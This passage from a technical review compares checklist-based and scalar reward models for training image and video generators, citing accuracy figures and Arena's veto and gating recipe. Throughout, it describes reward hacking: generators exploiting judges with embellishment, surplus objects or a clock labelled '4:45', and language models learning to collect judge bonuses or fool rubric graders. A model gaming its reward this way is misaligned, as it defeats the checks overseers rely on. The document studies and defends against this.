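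2. It splits the prompt into claims that each state one requirement, and labels each claim critical or minor.
3. It checks every claim against both the graph and the clip, and marks it supported, partially supported or contradicted.
4. It writes a short analysis and gives a score from 1 to 5. A clip gets 5 if the evidence supports every claim and 1 if it contradicts every critical claim.

Suppose the toddler drinks first and plays afterwards. The check might look like this:

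| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There is a water bottle | Listed in the graph | Supported |
| The toddler plays on the grass | Graph: runs on grass, 4–8 s | Supported |
| The toddler drinks | Missing from the graph, visible in the clip | Supported |
| He plays before he picks up the bottle | Graph: holds bottle, 0–3 s; runs on grass, 4–8 s | Contradicted |

The model, Qwen3.5-9B, first learned to write scene graphs from about 307,000 clips. It then learned the whole procedure from 83,000 evaluations, whose claim checks came from a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. When the larger model's score differed from the human score, it tried again after seeing the human score, so it could have invented reasons to justify it. Kim and colleagues compared 350 evaluations before and after these corrections. About 18% of the claim verdicts changed, and the share of reasons grounded in the evidence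 fell only from 82.3% to 79.9%.

### Does the scene graph help?

Kim and colleagues built a test from 600 pairs of clips that differ mainly in timing, such as the same two events in opposite orders. Each clip has its own description. A reward model passes a pair only if it scores the matching clip higher for both descriptions, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

SG-PVR passed 31.4% of the time, UnifiedReward 2.0 30.8%, VideoScore2 16.1% and VisionReward 0.5%. SG-PVR averaged 29.7% over three training runs, so it performs about as well as UnifiedReward 2.0, which gives scores without checking claims. VisionReward probably gave most pairs equal scores, which count as failures, because it has only four yes-or-no questions about the prompt. People score 98.2% on the benchmark that supplied half of the pairs, so current reward models are still very poor at judging the order and timing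 of events.

The next table compares versions of SG-PVR on this test and on how often the 1-to-5 alignment score exactly matches the human score for 500 other clips:

| Version | Timing test | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked against clip and graph | **31.4** | 39.8 |
| Claims checked against clip only | 30.5 | 39.2 |
| Claims checked against clip and a written caption | 26.2 | 36.0 |
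| Free-form reasoning with clip and graph | 21.8 | 42.8 |
| Free-form reasoning with clip only | 25.6 | 35.6 |
| Score without reasoning | 20.2 | **45.4** |

Checking claims one by one accounts for most of the gain on timing. Adding the graph raises the result by 0.9 points, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. Adding the graph to free-form reasoning makes the result worse.

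The graph helped more on MJ-Bench-Video. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 71.2% on prompts about a change of state and from 37.5% to 46.4% on static scenes. A static scene has no order of events to track, so some of the benefit may come from listing the objects rather than from the times.

The graph also introduces errors. GPT-5.4 checked graphs for 220 clips and found 98.9% of the objects correct, but only 81.3% of the relations. The graphs were also incomplete, covering 23.4% of the prompt requirements visible in the clips and only 11.5% of the actions.

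Most of these errors don't seem to affect the final score, because the model can still use the clip. When Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted the graphs, alignment accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points, and inserting false entries changed 6–7% of the related verdicts. Graphs were no worse for clips whose scores were badly wrong than for clips whose scores were slightly wrong. The graph probably makes the answers somewhat more reliable, but the evidence for this is weakest on timing, the problem the graph was meant to solve.

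### Too many claims, and a score that isn't a sum

The last row of the table raises doubts about question-based reward models in general, because the version that scores clips without any reasoning matched human alignment scores most often, though it was worst on timing.

Splitting a prompt too finely may be part of the reason. On prompts with no events and more than eight claims, SG-PVR was right 35.7% of the time and free-form reasoning 53.6%. A description of a still landscape can produce many small claims, each of which gives the model another chance to make a mistake. On prompts with several events, the two methods were about equally accurate.

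SG-PVR also doesn't add up its verdicts. It produces a score after reading them, so nobody can recompute the result exactly. Given the claims, verdicts and scoring rules, GPT-5.4 produced the same score only 70.8% of the time.

Kim and colleagues tried replacing this last step with a sum. Alignment accuracy fell from 39.8% to 36.2% with equal weights, and to 35.0% when critical claims counted four times as much as minor ones. They set those weights by hand, and weights fitted to human scores might have done better.

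### Few of these models have trained a generator

SG-PVR has been used only to choose among finished clips, not to train a generator. Using it to pick the best of eight clips from the generator Wan2.1-1.3B, instead of picking one at random, raised the score for correct object counts from 45.7 to 58.8, but the motion score only from 38.3 to 39.3. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet trained a generator with FIRM-Video either. *Loupe* (2026) trains with criteria written for each prompt, but it trains an agent that looks up facts and plans the video, not the generator.

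Few video reward models that add up answers or criterion scores have been used to train a generator. Besides VisionReward, the clearest examples are MJ-Video and RewardVerse.

Tong and colleagues used MJ-Video to train VideoCrafter2 on 5,000 prompts. Human ratings of video quality rose from 56.3 to 69.9, compared with 64.5 after training with VideoScore. Ratings for matching the prompt rose from 68.8 to 79.2, compared with 74.8 for VideoScore. Three of the four reported VBench scores also improved slightly, but none of the four covers flicker or the order of events.

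In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) write weighted criteria for each prompt before the model receives the clip. As in RubricRL, the model therefore can't choose criteria to suit a verdict. It scores the clip from 1 to 5 on each criterion and adds up the weighted scores. The model learned from only 480 pairs of clips. Its scores had a correlation of 0.53 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for a model trained on the same pairs without criteria.

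A model without written criteria can still be more accurate if it has more data. On a large set of visual quality comparisons, with ties left out, RewardVerse agreed with people 66.0% of the time and VisionReward 59.0%. VideoReward, which uses no written criteria, reached 75.6%, partly because it had trained on closely related data.

Tang and colleagues then used RewardVerse and VideoReward to train the generator Wan-2.2-A14B for visual quality. VBench's imaging score rose from 0.640 to 0.653 with RewardVerse and to 0.648 with VideoReward. The difference was larger in VBench's score for matching the text, which neither reward was targeting. That score rose from 0.428 to 0.446 with RewardVerse and fell to 0.392 with VideoReward. This is encouraging evidence that written criteria can limit side effects, but the training covered only visual quality, so it doesn't show whether such criteria can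 teach a generator to put events in the right order.

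## Arena's recipe: combining a checklist with a preference score

A developer can combine written criteria with a scalar preference model. In October 2026, Ban and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles and the ranking company Arena described how they did this to train two open image generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4.

Arena trained the generator on 10,000 requests its users had written. In each of 150 rounds, the generator made 24 images for each of 48 prompts, and the reward models scored all 1,152 images.

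### The two main rewards

The scalar preference model is Qwen3.6-27B, an open VLM, with an added layer that outputs one number. It was trained on roughly 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. Ban and colleagues slightly altered the brightness, contrast and color of the training images and added some noise, so that the score would depend less on such surface properties. They also repeated most experiments with PickScore, an older public model, in place of the Qwen model.

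The checklist covers what each prompt asks for. Gemini 3 Pro split the prompts into 182,230 yes-or-no questions, an average of 18 and a maximum of 70 per prompt, and recorded which questions depend on others, as in Cho and colleagues' method. Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

The questions come from an earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which also tested how well a VLM answers them. One person answered 1,810 such questions about 100 images, and the slightly older Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer 91.9% of the time. Asking all the questions about an image in a single call was slightly more accurate than asking them one by one. For long checklists, it also takes much less compute than RubricRL's separate calls.

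### How each reward fails alone

Ban and colleagues' main measure is the trained generator's win rate against the original. For each of 1,000 other prompts from Arena, Gemini 3.5 Flash compares one image from each generator, in both orders. If training hasn't improved the generator, its win rate should be about 50%.

FLUX.2-dev reached 50.7% when trained on the preference score alone and 36.6% when trained on the checklist alone. With both rewards it reached 58.9%.

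Training on the preference score pushed the images toward generic embellishment. As training went on, the generator lost more and more comparisons on how well it followed the prompt, though its images stayed at least as attractive. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single score, because an easy gain in attractiveness can make up for a missing object.

Training on the checklist reduced detail, probably because the checklist has no questions about beauty. Surprisingly, it also removed some of the style and scenery specified in the prompts.

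The votes may be partly responsible for the preference model's weakness, because few voters are likely to check a long list of requirements before they choose a picture. *Arena-T2I Hard* includes a benchmark of 310 real prompts that average about 430 words and 30 questions each. Recraft V4 came fourth of 11 generators on this checklist but 29th on Arena's leaderboard, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 came tenth on the checklist and 15th on the leaderboard.

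Using more preference models doesn't help. In the same paper, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on a mixture of four public reward models won only 38.2% of comparisons with the original generator. Training the generator on HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its checklist score by about 14%. By contrast, training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and the checklist together raised its checklist score by 10.5%, compared with 6.8% for the checklist alone.

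Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found similar side effects in another generator, Janus-Pro. A preference reward led to unrealistic, oversaturated colors. Rewards from an object detector and from a model that scores how well the image matches the prompt led to simple scenes built around the requested object. All of these rewards also led to malformed objects and bodies, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

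Combining the preference reward with the object detector only partly reduced these problems. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly faulty image for the same prompt. Neither reward reliably detected the faults, so combining the two couldn't reliably correct those faults. The preference reward scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than guessing, and the object detector gave both images the same score in 143.

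### Surplus objects, and when they are welcome

Training on the checklist and the preference score together can also fail in its own way. In one of Ban and colleagues' examples, the prompt describes children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator draws the steam but also puts a solid wooden horse on the table. A solid horse probably makes the judge more likely to answer "yes" to a question about toys, and the checklist has no question about whether the picture contains anything extra.

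Ban and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 26,213 constraint questions, worded so that "yes" means the image complies. Some cover explicit restrictions, such as a plain background. Another is whether the image is free of prominent objects and decoration not requested in the prompt.

Extra objects aren't always a mistake, though. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may welcome flowers beside it. When constraint questions applied to every prompt, the generator removed harmless background detail and sometimes left a plain white background.

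The solution is to count the constraint score only for strict prompts. Gemini labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and 3,140 of the 10,000 are strict. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, and "cat in red moccasins" is open. This gate is fairly crude, since it also excludes the constraint score for neutral prompts that contain explicit restrictions.

To check the gate, two authors labeled 400 prompts by hand as strict or not, and Gemini's labels matched theirs on 89.5% of them. Gemini missed 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict, and 20 of the 120 it labeled strict were not. When Gemini wrongly labels a prompt strict, the generator can lose reward for details that the user would have welcomed.

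### Judge errors that training can find

If the judge answers 92% of questions correctly, the importance of the other 8% depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which covers language models, gives a simple formula for random errors. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share ρ₊ of bad outputs and wrongly rejects a share ρ₋ of good ones. The average reward for a good output then exceeds the average for a bad one by

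1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

With both error rates at 8%, the difference is 0.84 instead of 1. The reward is weaker but still points in the right direction.

A systematic error depends on some property of the output, and a generator can learn to produce that property. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that such errors can slow a language model's training, stop its progress or make it collapse, depending on the type of error.

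*Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) describes a prompt for an analog clock showing exactly 4:45, with a VLM judging whether the image showed that time. The system searched for a high-scoring image and found one with "4:45" written on the clock face. The search ran during generation and involved no training, but a generator in training could discover the same trick. Splitting the question into several simpler ones and adding up the answers was more robust, which is an argument for checklists.

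In more controlled experiments on text, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a judge's score for features such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the language model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model tended to find the bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already correlated with good answers. If the same is true of images, a polished photographic look would be easy to exploit, because many good images have it.

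Ban and colleagues use each prompt's full checklist every time, and fixed criteria may add to the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on medical rubrics and graded it with both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step usually reduced the decline, and in the best case raised the stronger judge's score late in training by 7 points.

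Accuracy on normal responses is a poor guide to this risk. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two versions of a judge were right on 95.0% and 95.3% of criteria for normal responses, but the more accurate version gave undeserved credit to 21.2% of responses designed to fool it, compared with 18.0% for the other. The 91.9% agreement in *Arena-T2I Hard* likewise doesn't show how easily a generator could exploit the remaining errors.

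Ban and colleagues looked for exploits after training. They examined 205 failures of the generator trained with gated constraints and found two recurring problems. One was garbled or unrequested text, such as nonsense lettering on a napkin. The other was a drift toward photorealism when the prompt asked for a different style, such as that of the Swedish illustrator Elsa Beskow.

Arena wrote a detector for each problem. For garbled text, the judge answers a question about the image alone. For photorealism, it compares the image with one from the original generator and picks the more photorealistic one, because it is hard to tell from a single image how much photorealism is too much. A language model selects beforehand which prompts each detector applies to, so a user who asks for a photograph can still get one. The detectors cover only exploits that people have already noticed.

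### Normalizing, gating and vetoing

The preference score can be any number, while the checklist and constraint scores run from 0 to 1. In a plain sum, the preference score could easily dominate. Ban and colleagues therefore standardize each score separately:

z = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the raw score from one reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward's scores over the current batch of images. A z of 1 means one standard deviation above average, whichever reward it comes from.

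A detected exploit then changes the preference part:

z′ = z − v · max(z, 0)

The value of v is 1 if an applicable detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. With v = 1, a positive preference score becomes zero and a negative one stays the same. This is the veto. The total is

R = z′(preference) + z(checklist) + g · z(constraints),

where g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. Each part has a weight of 1. Training then compares the totals of images made from the same prompt, as in Flow-GRPO.

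Suppose the prompt is "a flat cartoon fox on a plain white background", which is strict. Image A is a glossy, photorealistic fox, and image B is a plain cartoon fox. Also suppose the batch has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for preference, 0.8 and 0.1 for the checklist, and 0.8 and 0.2 for constraints:

| | Image A, raw | Image A, z | Image B, raw | Image B, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 7.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
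| Checklist | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Constraints | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Sum** | **8.6** | **2.5** | **4.3** | **2.2** |
| **Sum after the veto** | | **0.0** | | **2.2** |

In the raw sum, image A's lead comes entirely from its preference score, and the other two rewards hardly matter. Standardizing shrinks the lead to 0.3. The photorealism detector then cancels image A's 2.5 points, so image B wins. If the prompt were neutral, the constraint row would not count and image B's total would be 1.2, but image B would still win after the veto.

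Separate normalization may matter less than the other rules. *Arena-T2I Hard* standardized scores within each prompt's images, and this method won only 51.3% of comparisons against a plain weighted sum. Its main benefit may be that developers don't have to search for good weights, since setting every weight to 1 worked well enough.

Under the veto, an image that passes the detector only keeps the preference points it has already earned, so an unattractive image gains nothing by passing. If "no exploit found" were instead added as a fourth reward, every image that passed would earn something, and the generator could collect that reward in undesirable ways, such as by removing all lettering from a poster.

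This makes the veto harder, but not impossible, to game. In the example, image A would get its 2.5 points back if the detector missed it, so the generator can still raise its reward by producing photorealistic images that the detector misses. The veto is also mild, because a flagged image gets the same preference score as an average one, and a flagged image with below-average appeal loses nothing.

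### How much each rule helps

The table gives win rates in percent over the original FLUX.2-dev. GPT-5.4 judged the images as well as Gemini. The last four rows all include the gated constraints:

| Reward used in training | Arena model, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and checklist | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| Constraints added for every prompt | 60.5 | 55.6 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
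| Constraints added for strict prompts only | 64.2 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| Detectors as an added reward | 52.6 | 47.3 | 41.9 | 41.1 |
| Detectors as a veto | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Average of two generators, with and without the veto | **66.0** | **57.2** | **62.6** | **62.3** |

The evidence is strongest for the veto, which beats the added reward by 9 to 17 points in all four columns. Standardizing may partly explain this. If a detector flags 5% of images and its result is standardized as a reward, a flagged image gets −4.4 and every other image gets 0.2. One false alarm could then outweigh all the other rewards.

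However, the generator trained with the veto had about the same overall win rate as the one trained without detectors. It won more often because of clean lettering or better prompt following, but lost more clearly on other prompts. Ban and colleagues don't report how often either exploit appeared before and after. Averaging the learned parameters of the two generators gave the best result in every column, apparently because they fail on different prompts.

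Hong and colleagues showed that an added detector can work. They wrote one question about unrealistic faults, automatically improved its wording on about 200 images, and used a VLM's answer to it as an extra reward. Combined with the preference reward, this raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55, as judged by GPT-4o. Their reward uses the probability of "no" instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and visible faults were common in all their training runs, so the reward may have given the generator a useful training signal on most images.

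The evidence for the constraint questions is less consistent. In all four columns, limiting them to strict prompts was better than applying them to every prompt, though by only 0.6 points in one. Compared with leaving the questions out, using them only for strict prompts added 5.3 and 7.4 points in two columns and almost nothing in the other two. Ban and colleagues report gains under Gemini of 7.1 and 4.9 points in their text, but their table shows 5.3 and 0.4.

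The constraint questions helped more with Ideogram-4. With Gemini as the judge, its win rate was 26.6% with the preference score alone, 40.1% with the checklist added and 55.3% with gated constraints as well. All three versions had an extra reward for correct lettering, because training had damaged Ideogram's ability to write text. Ban and colleagues saw no clear exploits in this generator and didn't add detectors.

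Training the preference model on more votes also helped, even with the checklist in place. Under Gemini, the recipe with gated constraints reached 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, and 64.2% with all of them.

### What human voters preferred

The win rates come from VLMs, which may share blind spots with the VLM that supplied the training reward. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared images from a generator trained with reinforcement learning against images from the untrained generator, where a VLM picked the best of 16. Among images that people considered wrong, another VLM passed 34.7% of the picks but only 18.8% of the trained generator's images. A VLM from a different developer made the same kind of mistake. A judge that resembled the training reward instead favored the trained generator and overestimated its lead, at 10.8 points compared with 5.5 in human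 judgments.

Human votes are therefore more convincing. Ban and colleagues entered their generators on Arena's public leaderboard, where users compare two images without knowing which models made them. With training, FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1132.8 to 1202.1. On this scale, a 69-point lead means people should prefer the trained generator in about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4 rose from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 53%, and became the highest-ranked open model.

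The leaderboard result supports the recipe as a whole, but not each rule individually. Only the original FLUX.2-dev, the version with gated constraints (1190.3) and the averaged version received scores. The last two differ by 12 points, which is within the margin of error. Voters never saw the versions trained on one reward alone or with the detectors as an added reward.

In a separate test of the basic combination, *Arena-T2I Hard* collected 1,899 human votes comparing Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on both PickScore and the checklist, with six alternatives. Voters preferred it to the version trained on PickScore alone 56.2% of the time and to the original generator 55.9% of the time. With roughly 300 votes per comparison, these leads are only just larger than chance could easily explain.

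Ban and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed, so we don't know how much the win rates would vary between runs. For each run they also tested five saved copies on the 1,000 prompts and reported the best, which makes all the figures slightly too high. On 791 MMRB2 prompts that were not used to choose the copies, the averaged generator still won 60.1% of comparisons. But adding the gated constraints to preference and checklist raised the win rate by only 0.7 points from 55.6%.

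No person checked the 182,230 questions either. If Gemini misread a prompt, the generator was rewarded for the same misreading.

Some of the authors also work for the company that runs the leaderboard. They trained the preference model on Arena's votes and the generators on Arena's prompts, then reported how Arena's voters judged the results. Training this way is sensible for pleasing those voters, and the votes were blind, but other users may want different qualities in a picture. Ban and colleagues plan to release 1,000 of the training prompts. With these prompts and PickScore, which is already public, their averaged generator reached 61.5% under Gemini, so other groups should be able to test much of the recipe without Arena's votes.

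## Accuracy, cost and inspectability compared

Question-based reward models differ mainly in who writes the questions and who sets the weights. These choices also determine what a user can inspect or change. In the table, the accuracy column gives the preference accuracy of the question-based model in percent, followed by that of the most comparable rival:

| System | Who writes the questions | Who sets the weights | Answers | Accuracy | What a user can inspect or change |
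|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReward (video) | Researchers | Regression on human choices | Yes or no | 67.6 vs. 73.6 (VideoReward) | Every answer and weight |
| Collins and colleagues' attribute model | Researchers | Regression on human ratings | Predicted attributes | Lower than the direct model | Every attribute and weight |
| AutoRubric-T2I | Gemini, from human choices | Regression on human choices | Probability of "yes" | 62.5 vs. 59.4 (HPSv3 on MMRB2), 63.9 vs. 74.0 (HPSv3 on HPDv3) | Every answer and weight, though some criteria are unclear |
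| RubricRL | o4-mini, for each prompt | Equal weights | Yes or no | Not reported | Every answer, and the kinds of criteria |
| RubricRM | The reward model, for each pair | The reward model | 0 to 4 | 72.0 vs. 60.2 (HPSv3 on MMRB2) | Criteria, weights and scores for one pair at a time |
| MJ-Video | Researchers | A gate, for each clip | Decimal scores | 70.3 vs. 69.1 (VideoScore on GenAI-Bench) | Scores and weights for one clip at a time |
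| SG-PVR | The reward model, for each prompt | No weighted sum | Supported, partly supported or contradicted | 31.4 vs. 30.8 (UnifiedReward 2.0 on timing) | Claims and verdicts, but not the step to the score |
| RewardVerse | The reward model, for each prompt | The reward model | 1 to 5 | 66.0 vs. 75.6 (VideoReward on visual quality) | Criteria and weights, before scoring any clip |
| Arena's checklist | Gemini, for each prompt | Equal weights | Yes or no | Not reported | Every answer, and which prompts are strict |

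Each comparison uses a different test, so its two numbers can be compared only with each other. The SG-PVR figures are the share of timing tests passed, and guessing would pass 25% of them.

### VisionReward on another team's benchmark

The VisionReward figures come from Liu and colleagues, who built VideoGen-RewardBench to test reward models on about 26,500 pairs of clips from the newest generators at the time. Annotators picked the better clip overall and compared each pair on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt.

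Their own reward model, VideoReward, started from a VLM with 2 billion parameters. It learned end to end from 182,000 compared pairs, without written questions, and gives one score for each of the three qualities. These are the accuracies with ties left out:

| Reward model | Overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to prompt | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50.3 | 49.9 | 49.6 | 50.4 | 49.8 |
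| VideoScore | 50.2 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 | 71.7 |
| VisionReward | 67.6 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 72.4 |
| VideoReward | **73.6** | **75.7** | **74.7** | **72.2** | **72.9** |

VideoReward leads VisionReward by 6 points overall, a gap far too large to be chance with so many pairs. On GenAI-Bench, which has short, older clips, the two models score nearly the same. On the newer clips, VisionReward still does much better than VideoScore, which does no better than random scores.

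The results for separate qualities are more worrying, because a breakdown of the score is one of the main reasons to use a checklist. VisionReward trails by 11 to 17 points on these qualities, and each of its separate scores is less accurate than its total. With ties counted, it gets 47.43% on visual quality and 59.03% on motion, while random scores get 47.42% and 59.07%. This measure uses the tie threshold that gives each model its best result, so the near-identical figures suggest that VisionReward did best when almost every pair counted as a tie.

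VideoReward has an advantage on this benchmark because the same team labeled its training data and the test pairs, so Tang and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. The accuracies they list for both models match the earlier results, apart from rounding, so their table probably repeats those results and doesn't confirm them independently.

Tang and colleagues do provide a newer test, adapted from the 2026 benchmark EvalVerse, in which people rated clips on qualities such as lighting, action and logic. The table gives average correlations with those ratings across the ten qualities that all the models cover. The first column measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line, and the second compares only their order:

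| Reward model | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| VideoReward | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| VideoScore2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| RewardVerse | **0.55** | **0.45** |

VisionReward is slightly ahead of VideoReward on one measure and slightly behind on the other. RewardVerse leads on both, but it trained on pairs rated for the same qualities. So VideoReward clearly beats VisionReward on the benchmark from VideoReward's own team, but most of that advantage disappears on the other two.

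### How few comparisons are fair

None of these tests shows whether written questions reduce accuracy. VisionReward's judge is more than six times as large as VideoReward, and VideoReward was trained on about 100 times as many human comparisons as VisionReward used to fit its video weights. A fair test would use the same VLM and human data for both models and vary only whether the score depends on written criteria.

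For the systems in the first table, the closest tests are these:

| Test | Measure | With criteria | Without criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues' two models | Prediction of image ratings | Worse | Better |
| MJ-Video | Accuracy on three test sets | About 5% higher | |
| RubricRM's base model, trained on the same pairs | Accuracy on MMRB2 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| RewardVerse's base model, trained on the same 480 pairs | Correlation with ratings | 0.53 | 0.44 |
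| RewardVerse's base model, untrained | Accuracy on 240 pairs | 75.4 | 79.5 |
| SG-PVR | Exact match with alignment ratings | 39.8 | 45.4 |
| SG-PVR | Timing tests passed | 31.4 | 20.2 |

The results are mixed, and the tests aren't entirely fair, because wherever criteria helped, the models also had extra information. MJ-Video learned from human ratings on each criterion, RubricRM from Gemini's written analyses, RewardVerse from starting criteria that Gemini wrote, and SG-PVR from a larger model's claim checks. Even with extra information, training on criteria doesn't always improve accuracy. On one image-editing benchmark in *RubricRM*, the smaller model scored 85.4% when trained only on human choices and 83.3% when trained on rubrics.

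The untrained test in Tang and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the criteria, because it uses the same untrained VLM with and without them. With criteria, the VLM gave about nine fewer correct answers out of 240, which could be due to chance. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding criteria instead raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.49 to 0.59 on about 1,000 clips. A stronger model may be better at applying the criteria.

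Only Collins and colleagues compared a fixed checklist with fitted weights to a direct model given the same inputs, and the models they used are now old. AutoRubric-T2I and HPSv3++ use the same current VLM, but HPSv3++ scores 23 points higher on HPDv3 partly because it has far more human comparisons.

More comparisons alone might not close that gap. When Xu and colleagues fitted VisionReward's image weights to 8,000 comparisons instead of 4,000, its accuracy stayed the same. With a fixed set of questions, extra data only makes the weights more precise, while a scalar preference model can also learn new image features from it.

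### When no question covers the difference

A checklist loses accuracy when people prefer a clip for something that none of its questions covers. This can happen even with a long list, because generators improve. A question about rough details may separate clips from 2023 well, but if nearly every newer clip gets a "yes", it no longer distinguishes them. People may now notice finer differences in texture or timing.

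VisionReward shows signs of this. Many of its scores in Tang and colleagues' EvalVerse test were near the top of the range. Liu and colleagues attribute VisionReward's weaker results on newer clips to difficulty judging their better detail and smoother motion.

Adding harder questions could help, but the developer would have to label examples and retrain the judge. The developer can update a scalar preference model using only new comparisons, without having to specify what changed.

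### When the judge answers wrongly

The right question doesn't help much if the judge often gets it wrong. Suppose clip A has some quality and clip B lacks it. Also suppose the judge is right with probability p, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". The judge then says "yes" to clip A with probability p and to clip B with probability 1 − p. The average difference between their answers is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

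The next table applies this to two of VisionReward's questions about an object's shape throughout the video, using the accuracies published by Xu and colleagues. The last three columns assume that the judge's errors on the two clips are independent:

| Question | Accuracy | Average difference | Favors the right clip | Same answer for both | Favors the wrong clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape perfectly maintained? | 54.2% | 0.08 | 29% | 50% | 21% |
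| Is the shape not chaotic? | 93.5% | 0.87 | 87% | 12% | 0.4% |

"Perfectly maintained" has a weight of 0.184. A clip that really keeps its shape would therefore gain only about 0.015 points, on average, over one that doesn't. A weight 12 times as large would restore the average advantage to 0.184, but it wouldn't make the answers more reliable, and the wrong clip would then gain 2.2 points in 21% of such pairs.

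The 0.87 is probably too high, because the published accuracies combine "yes" and "no" cases. If the judge is right with probability p₁ when the true answer is "yes" and p₂ when it is "no", the average difference is p₁ + p₂ − 1. A judge that called every clip "not chaotic" might be just as accurate, but its average difference would be zero.

The formula also fails for the question about whether a clip fully complies with the laws of physics. At 36.6% accuracy, the formula gives a difference of −0.27, which would mean that "yes" usually indicates the worse clip, but people tend to prefer the clips that get a "yes". The judge probably errs mostly in one direction.

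Accuracy also depends on how the system records an answer. In their untrained test, Tang and colleagues compared scores that the VLM wrote out with scores calculated from its probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5. When both methods used criteria, the written scores tied on 164 of the 240 pairs, while the calculated scores never tied. If ties count as half right, accuracy was 57.5% with written scores and 75.4% with calculated ones. The gain was about as large without criteria. In this test, the answer format affected accuracy far more than the criteria did.

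### When one flaw should outweigh everything else

A sum can also give the wrong result when every answer is correct. Suppose the prompt is "a chef slices an onion". Clip A looks beautiful, but halfway through, the chef's arm melts into the table. Clip B is a little rough, but the chef stays intact. With VisionReward's weights, and with the same answers to all other questions, the scores are:

| Question | Weight | Clip A | Clip B |
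|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape perfectly maintained? | 0.184 | no | yes |
| Is the shape not chaotic? | 0.264 | no | yes |
| Are the details very refined? | 0.429 | yes | no |
| Is the image quality very stable? | 0.269 | yes | no |
| **Points from these answers** | | **0.698** | **0.448** |

VisionReward gives clip A a 56% chance of being preferred, although most people would presumably choose clip B. A developer could put more weight on "not chaotic", but the weight would have to be about 6, nearly as much as all the others together, to outweigh every combination of merits. One wrong answer from the judge could then put an excellent clip at the bottom of the ranking.

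Even that weight couldn't make sharpness count only when the chef is intact, because a sum gives sharpness the same weight either way.

A rule can express this and still let a user recompute the score. For example, the system could count sharpness only if the answer to "not chaotic" is "yes", much as Cho and colleagues count a question about an object's color only if the object is present.

The little evidence available suggests that summing the answers reduces accuracy less than missing questions or bad answers do. Replacing SG-PVR's final judgment with an equally weighted sum lowered its score by 3.6 points, and AutoRubric-T2I's sum was almost as accurate on MMRB2 as the single verdict in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*.

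Researchers could measure the three losses more directly. Replacing the judge's answers with the annotators' and refitting the weights would show how much wrong answers reduce accuracy. Fitting a small decision tree to the same corrected answers would show how much accuracy is lost by combining them in a weighted sum. The remaining errors would come from missing questions or from disagreement between people.

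### What a score costs to compute

A scalar preference model scores a clip in one pass through its network, while VisionReward's judge has to answer up to 64 questions. Xu and colleagues don't report how long that takes. For images, Kao and colleagues estimate that AutoRubric-T2I, with its 20 criteria, needs about 510 trillion arithmetic operations per image, compared with about 24 trillion for a scalar model built on a VLM and about 0.15 trillion for a small older model such as PickScore.

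They also estimate that 180,000 answers take 1.5 to 3 hours on four A6000 graphics processors, or 17 to 33 answers per second. At that rate, scoring an image takes about a second. Each round of their generator training uses 24 images for each of 48 prompts and requires 23,040 answers, which would take 12 to 23 minutes. With only one answer per image, judging would take about a minute or less. The actual training used eight processors that were more powerful than the A6000, so judging should be faster there.

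The effect on total training time is smaller, because generating the images also takes time. For example, RubricRL's ten criteria per image only about doubled training time compared with CLIPScore.

The easiest way to reduce VisionReward's computation is to skip the video questions with zero weight, which removes 55% of the calls. Answering several questions at once on the same processor shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

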